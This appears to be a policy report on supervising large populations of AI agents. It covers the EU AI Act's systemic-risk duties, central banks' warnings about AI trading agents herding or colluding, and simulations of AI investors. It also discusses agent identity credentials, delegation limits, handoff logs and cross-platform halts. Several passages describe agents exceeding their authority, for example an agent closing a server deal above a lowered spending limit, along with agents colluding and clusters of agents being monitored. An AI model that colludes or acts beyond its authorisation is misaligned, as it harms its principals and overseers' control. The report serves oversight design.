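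| Oversight of critical suppliers | Registers of technology contracts | Power to designate and inspect suppliers | A list of the models and price feeds the firms share |

### What "systemic risk" means in the AI Act

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on things like health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

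The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate other models. An AI model normally counts as systemically important because of what it can do, whereas a bank does because of its position among other institutions.

Suppose a million home-energy agents run on a small model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. A shared flaw could make them all switch on at once, which would be a systemic risk in the financial sense. The Commission could consider the model's wide use when deciding whether to designate it, but would have to find its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Even if it did, a flaw that any simple program might have is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities.

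#### The duties in Article 55

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

These duties suit harm that starts in one model. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to restrict or recall the model. If copies of a model shared a dangerous flaw, one order could change the agents at thousands of firms faster than any supervisor of the individual firms could. But if the energy firms used three different models, there would be no single model to correct.

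#### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. It covers models, not the AI systems built on them, though signatories should consider the software that others can be expected to integrate a model into. At a minimum, signatories must do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market.

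The chapter lists collusion and coordination failures with other AI systems among its sources of risk, but every signatory has to assess only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Interaction between systems matters if it contributes to one of these or to another systemic risk that the provider identifies. A provider worried about cyberattacks should therefore test groups of its agents, but may never consider whether they would all charge cars at the same moment.

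The European Commission also has signatories recognise the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Two providers could use shared infrastructure to test their models together. But this recognition appears in the chapter's introductory principles, which do not commit any company to a joint test.

The experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the computing threshold and urged the Commission to keep the focus on the most advanced ones. That focus makes sense for a small office concerned with dangerous new capabilities, but it would leave out most of the cheap, widely used models that could make many agents react alike.

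### What financial authorities expect from AI agents

Financial authorities have become more concerned about AI agents but have not reported a crisis caused by them. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. He named herding as a possible future risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that AI trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

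The Committee's view has changed similarly. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says the Committee expected risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms expanded their use of advanced AI. In its November report, the Bank added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and the interactions among them. The report also said that firms' use of the same technologies and providers was deepening connections across the financial system.

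Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Committee's view that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each worked as intended. It also cites an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. Of the respondents, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures count firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control. The Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

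Consumers' agents could create a similar risk for banks. Suchitra Nair of the consulting firm Deloitte, quoted in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), warned that agents reacting to identical signals could make bank runs faster and more likely. If agents managed a fifth of a bank's €10 billion in deposits and all responded to the same rumour, they could withdraw €2 billion in minutes. Deposit insurance gives depositors less reason to flee a failing bank, but it would not stop agents from moving money elsewhere for a better interest rate. Some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter.

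The main international response so far addresses one firm at a time. The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities but can't issue binding rules. Its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposes 12 practices for the boards and senior managers of financial institutions. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists board oversight, choice of model, data governance and human oversight among them. These are sensible precautions, but ten banks could follow them all and still sell the same bond at the same time.

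### Do copies of a model really behave alike?

Simulation results are more complicated than the warnings about herding suggest. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, tested AI agents as investors in a mutual fund. Each agent decided whether to withdraw its money by redeeming its shares. If too many did so, the fund could fail and leave nothing for those who stayed. The researchers varied the fund's economic fundamentals, from so weak that it would fail whatever investors did to so strong that it would survive even if they all left.

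Some agents used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that kept prices high in the pricing experiments. These agents all redeemed their shares, even when the fund was strong. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

For example, suppose redeeming always pays 6, while staying usually pays 10 but occasionally pays nothing. A program that gives equal weight to its old estimate and its latest result lowers its estimate for staying from 10 to 5 after one bad outcome. Since 5 is less than 6, it then redeems every time, and unless it experiments with staying, it gets no new results to show that the bad outcome was rare. Coordination left all the investors worse off, unlike the pricing programs, which profited from it.

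Language-model agents never redeemed when the fund was strong. When its strength was in the middle range, where economic theory allows either everyone to stay or everyone to leave, identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Copies of a model may therefore act less alike than one would expect from the argument about shared flaws, at least when the situation is ambiguous. Anand and colleagues regard this unpredictability as a risk in itself.

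Giving each language-model agent slightly different private information about the fund made the agents' beliefs more similar, and they then took the same action. That would calm a market if they all stayed in the fund, but not if they all left. The result suggests that a regulator can't predict whether agents will act alike just by counting how many use the same model, because the agents' information and the way they learn also matter.

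These were simple games with one decision and no human investors. *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, aims to be more realistic. It will compare language models with rule-based programs as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June 2026 and had reported no results.

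Simulations could also help test safeguards. In 2024, Hall proposed testing trading algorithms among other algorithms, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2024). Breeden suggests exploring whether agents' goals could include public policy aims, and whether markets need something like circuit breakers for AI. For instance, a trading agent might have to sell more slowly when prices are already falling. But a fund that adopted this rule alone would get worse prices than its rivals in a crash, so a regulator would probably have to impose it on everyone.

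### Proposals to watch populations of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the most developed proposal for supervising large groups of agents. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that divide up the work, rather than as the single system safety researchers often imagine. Testing each agent separately could miss an AGI of this kind, because no single agent would have the dangerous ability.

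Under one proposal, agents would trade with one another in controlled digital markets with limited connections to the outside economy. The markets would have trading rules, reputations, audit records and circuit breakers, and could charge agents for harm to others. Supervisors would monitor the network of transactions for clusters of agents becoming unusually capable together. Safety checks on each agent would remain, along with outside regulation and liability.

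Suppose one agent finds software flaws, a second writes code to exploit them and a third rents computers. Each might pass its own safety test. If the three suddenly began sending most of their payments and messages to one another, the market's operator could pause them and investigate. But a legitimate security company's agents might show the same pattern, and Tomašev and colleagues have not tested how many false alarms this monitoring would produce.

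The proposal works only if agents stay inside the markets. A firm could require its suppliers' agents to use one, but someone who runs OpenClaw at home doesn't have to. Reid and colleagues expect failures on the scale of whole populations mainly in these open settings. They identify gaps in these settings that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, but they don't recommend particular policies.

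Gardhouse and colleagues criticise existing rules for focusing on separate AI models or systems and for relying on occasional checks. Continuous supervision could begin with something simpler than a controlled market, such as having model companies regularly report how many agents use each model and in which industries. If four models each ran a quarter of agents, two agents chosen at random would share a model 25% of the time. If one model ran 70% and the others 10% each, they would share one 52% of the time. Such reports would not reveal private conversations, but Anand and colleagues' results suggest that they would be only a rough guide to how similarly agents behave.

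Breeden raises the more ambitious possibility of a "digital twin", a computer model of the whole financial system that simulates how its participants would interact. It would be most useful if firms supplied up-to-date versions of their agents, but they might regard these as trade secrets.

### What finance has that AI agents lack

Bank supervisors can add up balance sheets because they are all measured in money. An energy regulator can add up kilowatts, and an exchange can add up orders. But regulators have no common unit for an agent that charges cars, another that posts accusations and a third that edits medical records. Supervising agents by the resource they share, such as a power line or a payment system, therefore seems more practical than supervising all of them together.

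Banks need licences, so supervisors have a complete list of them and can threaten to revoke the licence of any bank that refuses to cooperate. Anyone can start an AI agent, but many agents depend on a smaller number of model companies, cloud providers and payment systems. Authorities could put duties on those companies, as the EU's DORA does with banks' technology suppliers, although most of these duties wouldn't affect people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

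The lender of last resort, a central bank that supplies money when nobody else will, is the hardest thing to copy. The Bank of England could stop a fire sale of bonds in 2022 because it could create money to buy them. Electricity has a partial equivalent, since network operators keep power stations in reserve and can disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Neither would help a patient whose medical record several agents had leaked, because the information can't be made private again.

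A standby AI model could keep services running if the main one failed. Breeden has asked whether, in a similar way, one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions after a cyberattack. But if thousands of firms chose the same standby, its provider would need enough spare computing power for all of them, and their agents would all switch to one model during an emergency.

System-wide supervision of finance has had important failures, despite its advantages. The Bank of England had examined pension funds' borrowing in 2018, but bond yields rose further in 2022 than its test had assumed. The authorities still knew which funds to contact, what they owned and how to lend to the market. The network company could learn much of the same about the three energy firms from its meters, but it would need a regulator's backing to make the firms limit their load.

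## Who could identify, record and stop agents that belong to different owners?

Nobody can currently identify, record and stop agents that belong to different owners. Companies that many agents depend on, such as payment networks and online marketplaces, can do some of this for agents that use their services. Agents that people run on their own computers are the hardest to reach, because nobody is required to give them an identity and they can move from one service to another.

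### How a credential ties an agent to its principal

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to car number plates. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when there is a good reason, much as internet providers give subscriber information to criminal investigators.

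The link between an agent and its owner usually relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software keeps a private key, and an issuer signs a statement that the matching public key belongs to an agent of a particular company. When the agent contacts a shop, the shop sends a random number, the software signs it with the private key, and the shop checks the signature with the public key. An impostor who copied the issuer's statement but lacked the private key would fail this check.

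The owner could still attach a genuine credential to a different agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this "instance spoofing". It proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and linking it to the IDs of any instances it creates. In the paper's example, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores an ID with each call, and the police follow the links back to the user. The police might have traced the user through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time.

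An agent's ID also has to be recognizable outside the company that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording an agent's owner, operator, issuer and permitted tools, among other details. Recording the owner and operator separately would help with home-energy agents, since a household and an energy firm may share responsibility for the same agent.

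#### Delegation

Suppose a household lets an agent spend up to €200 on car charging this month, and the agent hands part of the task to another agent. Under the design in *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the second agent's permissions must fall within the first's, so the second agent can't deal with additional companies, take additional kinds of action or continue after the first agent's authority expires. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that without such a rule, a sub-agent could accumulate powers that the principal never granted.

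This doesn't necessarily limit the total. If the first agent creates five others and lets each spend €50, every limit is below €200, but the five can spend €250 together. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that would check each transaction against the total before it went through. That requires a shared record of what all the agents have spent. The three energy firms had no shared record of kilowatts.

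#### Revocation

A principal may also want to withdraw an agent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which revoking one agent's credential would cancel those of all the sub-agents below it, and other companies' systems would then reject all of these credentials. The principal can still be bound by deals with companies that acted in good faith before learning of the revocation.

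Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller did nothing wrong, and the buyer has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

Without a central provider, no one can reliably tell everyone who might check a credential that it has been revoked. Current decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly. If a credential lasts five minutes, an agent can keep using it for at most five minutes after being revoked, but an agent that runs for a year needs about 105,000 renewals. Reid and colleagues consider short-lived credentials a poor fit for long-running agents.

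### Agents without an issuer

Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no comparable source of credentials. Reid and colleagues point out that a company has no incentive to identify agents it doesn't control, and no participant in an open network can force the others to adopt an identity.

The number of agents on a platform can be a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 human owners for the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is an average of about 88 agents per person, though some agents may have had owners the researchers could not find. A person can have good reasons to run several agents, so the average does not prove fraud. But if a marketplace counted each agent's review once, one person with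 88 agents would outvote 87 customers with one agent each.

Common standards would make credentials easier to use across companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Srinivasan, NIST made agent identity and authentication a core research priority, and its concept paper discusses how to adapt existing identity standards to systems of several agents. This work could help companies that want to identify their agents, but it doesn't require them to, and Srinivasan sees the lack of a legal mandate as the main remaining gap.

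### What agents must disclose under Article 50

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) add that an agent must disclose the person on whose behalf it acts. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, it should design the agent to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely.

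Suppose the agent that arranges a patient's oxygen deliveries calls a pharmacist. It must tell the pharmacist that it is an AI system acting for the patient. The pharmacist then knows whom to contact about a mistake, and the patient's family might notice if a stranger's agent tried to change the order.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty to name the principal is less certain than the duty to disclose AI, because the guidelines are not binding and Article 50(1) mentions only the duty to disclose AI. A provider could argue that the Commission added a requirement that legislators left out.

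The guidelines exclude background communication between AI systems from Article 50(1) if nobody is meant to see the output. If the oxygen agent asks another company's agent when the supply will run out, neither agent has to identify itself or its principal under that rule. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) notes that machine-to-machine messages people don't perceive are also exempt from Article 50's separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

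Open-source AI systems have to comply with Article 50, but providers of open-source components that are not themselves AI systems don't have to. It may therefore be unclear who has to comply when someone assembles an agent at home from free components.

Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* proposes that providers tell people when several agents contributed to an output. The patient would then know that other companies' agents were involved, but not which ones. The paper also proposes verifiable identifiers that investigators and other systems could check, which would be more useful after an accident. Neither proposal would have helped with the transformer, because the households already knew whose agents were charging their cars, and the agents didn't communicate with one another, so they had no occasion to identify themselves.

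### What a record of each handoff would need

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff from one agent to another. Each record would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it.

This would work well in the oxygen case, where two companies' agents read the date "3/4" differently. The patient could identify the companies involved, and a court could see where the date changed from 4 March to 3 April.

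Those four items are not enough for every claim. If the two care companies in the penicillin case had bought their agents from the same developer, nobody could tell from the developer's name whose agent deleted the allergy entry. They could tell from the agent's identity, but only if somebody kept a register of who operated it. The record should also include the time and the agent's permissions at that moment, because the claim may depend mainly on whether anyone had authorised the agent to delete medical information.

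#### Keeping the records

Companies that keep their own records can lose or alter them. A central archive would be easier to search, but it would contain every company's secrets and attract hackers. Reid and colleagues suggest combining records from different organisations in a shared log that reveals tampering, with each participant signing the part about its own agents. The signature stops a company from later denying what it recorded, but it doesn't prove that the record is true.

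The companies could also keep the full text and send an independent body only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. Changing a single date in the text would produce a different fingerprint. A court could order a company to produce the text and check it against the fingerprint, without the independent body ever seeing the patient's diagnosis. This would not help if the company had deleted the text, so the law would also need to set a minimum storage period and a penalty for missing records.

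Somebody would need the authority to combine logs from different providers. The EU AI Act divides incident reports between the AI Office and national authorities. Nugteren wants the AI Office to develop methods for joint investigations, because each provider sees only its own logs.

#### Limits of mandatory logging

Even complete logs can leave the cause unclear. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI tools correctly identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Today's models would probably do better, but the task was hard for human experts too. They needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of the cases.

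Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to recording agents' handoffs than storage. If a million agents each made 200 handoffs a day, they would produce 73 billion records a year, a tiny fraction of what the US audit trail for shares already handles. But agents' messages are more revealing than share orders, because they can contain medical details, a customer's finances or the instructions that give a company's product its advantage.

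Srinivasan's proposal is convincing for handoffs between companies that involve health, large payments or control of equipment. Requiring the same record whenever one agent asks another for the weather would add cost and expose personal information for little benefit. Nugteren's version is more practical, since the level of detail and the storage period depend on the risk. But in the transformer case, even the strictest version would produce no record, because the three firms' agents never handed anything to one another.

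### Giving venues duties like those of exchanges

Stock exchanges admit known members, record their orders and can stop trading. Other venues could take on similar duties, but each sees only part of what an agent does:

| Venue | What it can usually see | What it could stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Offers, orders and reviews on its own site | An account, or all agent traffic on the site | The same agent's activity elsewhere |
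| Payment network | Who pays whom, and how much | A payment | Harm that involves no payment, such as a false accusation |
| Cloud host | The customer and the computing power used | The computers an agent runs on | Much of what the agent does, and agents on home computers |

Payment networks have made the most progress. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets holders of some bank cards authorise an agent to buy things. Reid and colleagues report that the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all recognise that an agent made the purchase. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's payment protocol links the user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction and returns a receipt. A law could build on these systems by requiring payment networks to refuse large agent purchases that lack a valid authorisation.

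Marketplaces could provide a separate entrance for agents, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If a harmful message started spreading from agent to agent, the marketplace could close that entrance and keep serving people. Agents would have a reason to use the channel if it were faster and more reliable than the ordinary website. But when the channel closed, agents that could use the ordinary website might switch to it, and tests to distinguish people from software are unreliable.

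The AI Act doesn't generally require venues to identify or stop agents. Under the European Commission's guidelines, hosting services and platforms that only pass on other people's AI content are not deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve labels that identify AI content, and other laws may require more. But a duty to identify or stop agents would probably need new legislation.

In their earlier paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues recommend introducing IDs gradually. Services could ask for an ID when an AI system moves a large sum of money or contacts people, and give systems without IDs more limited access. This seems sensible because it focuses on the actions most likely to cause harm and lets regulators find out whether IDs work before requiring them more widely.

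### Why agents are harder to halt than share trading

A trading halt works because every venue that trades the share must observe it, comparing the current price with a recent one shows when something is wrong, and most investors can safely wait a few minutes. Often, none of these conditions holds for agents that work across many venues.

Suppose three ticket websites each receive 1,000 orders a minute from agents and can handle 1,400. A faulty update makes some agents order the same tickets repeatedly, and one website blocks agents to protect itself. If its 1,000 orders a minute split evenly between its two competitors, each receives 1,500 and both fail.

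Reid and colleagues conclude that when a failure spreads through shared services, such as identity providers, model registries and large marketplaces, no operator can halt it alone. Operators would have to stop activity across several platforms and coordinate how to restore them. They have no forum for organising this and no legal cover for acting together. It is also unclear what protection an operator would have if stopping activity interrupted other people's business.

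That uncertainty could make an operator hesitate to stop agents. If a marketplace suspended 10,000 agents to stop a suspected attack, it might also block the agent ordering a patient's oxygen. The patient could sue over the halt, while victims of the attack could sue if the marketplace waited. Legislators could protect operators from liability when they stop agents in good faith and follow an agreed procedure, while still allowing claims for careless halts. They would also have to give competitors a lawful way to coordinate, since an agreement among marketplaces to exclude certain agents could look like a cartel.

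Agent systems have no obvious counterpart to a share's recent price, which stock exchanges use to decide when to halt trading. A sudden rise in orders might be an attack or the start of a popular sale. For shared resources, Reid and colleagues suggest automatic limits that first slow agents down and then pause the whole system if consumption keeps rising. They would keep the triggers secret so that agents can't exploit them. Secrecy would also reduce the temptation to rush to act before a halt, which is a risk with exchanges' published thresholds, but firms would find it harder to test whether their agents would respond safely.

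Pausing an agent can also leave a task half-finished, for example after it has cancelled an old insurance policy but before it has bought the new one. A safer rule would block new tasks and let agents complete those already under way, but a system would then have to tell a useful last step from the next stage of an attack. Reid and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before certain transactions become final. This would give people time to cancel a mistaken server purchase, but delaying an urgent medical order would be dangerous.

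### Applying this to the transformer

The transformer is easier to protect than most shared systems because one company owns it and all the electricity passes through it. That company could require each energy firm to register its chargers, naming the firm as operator and the household as principal. Household meters already measure the load. The firms would need to add signed records of their agents' commands and settings, so that they couldn't overwrite them later.

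A halt is also easier here than in most agent systems, because the network company can compare the load with the transformer's limit of 1,000 kW and most cars can wait to charge. When prices were low, the company could keep the load at 950 kW by letting two fleets charge while the third waited, and changing the waiting fleet every 20 minutes. Each fleet would charge for 40 minutes an hour, so a car that normally needed three hours would take about four and a half.

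The network company would have to restart the three fleets gradually, since restarting them all at once would push the load back to 1,100 kW. It would also need remote control of the chargers, a way to keep the patient's ventilator running, and the legal authority to delay customers' charging. Without that authority, a nurse whose car was not ready for a night shift might have a claim against the company, even though it had prevented the blackout.

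Most of this protection doesn't depend on knowing whom the agents act for. The company needs to know which chargers to switch off, but it doesn't have to investigate anyone first. Identity and records matter more after a failure, for example in finding out whether one fleet ignored an instruction to wait.

### Who would control the system, and who would stay outside it

An organisation that can cancel an agent's credential everywhere can shut down a business that depends on that agent. A marketplace with its own shopping agent might also treat a competitor's agent as suspicious. Having several issuers, requiring them to give reasons and allowing quick appeals would limit this power. But competition between issuers can lower standards, so somebody would have to supervise them. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. The research found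 that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Small developers could lose access if every service required an expensive credential. Chan and colleagues warn that people who run their own agents might have to use a large AI company's service instead. They suggest a free, automated issuer like Let's Encrypt, which provides security certificates for websites. But Let's Encrypt only checks that an applicant controls a web address. Checking the identities of millions of people would cost more, and a free service would need outside funding.

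Surveillance is the most serious objection to identifying every agent. Companies could use an ID to follow an agent across services, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people across websites, and a long-running personal agent could reveal a great deal about the person it acts for. Governments could demand the names behind IDs. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design for China in which one state body would know each person's true identity and another would know only the person's code and which agents belonged to it. Neither could connect an agent to a name by itself, but a government that controls both could order them to combine their records. An intermediary outside the government that released names only under a court order would offer better protection.

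People who want to avoid responsibility are the least likely to join a credential scheme, and others may lend them a credential. A service that agents need, such as a payment provider, can refuse those without credentials, but much of the internet is open to anyone.

The transformer would have the same problem. If 20 homeowners ran their own charging agents outside the scheme, each drawing 3 kW, the load would reach 1,010 kW even with one registered fleet paused. The network company could pause a second fleet to bring the load down to 860 kW, but the registered firms' customers would then wait longer while the 20 households charged without interruption. This would give more people a reason to stay outside the scheme.
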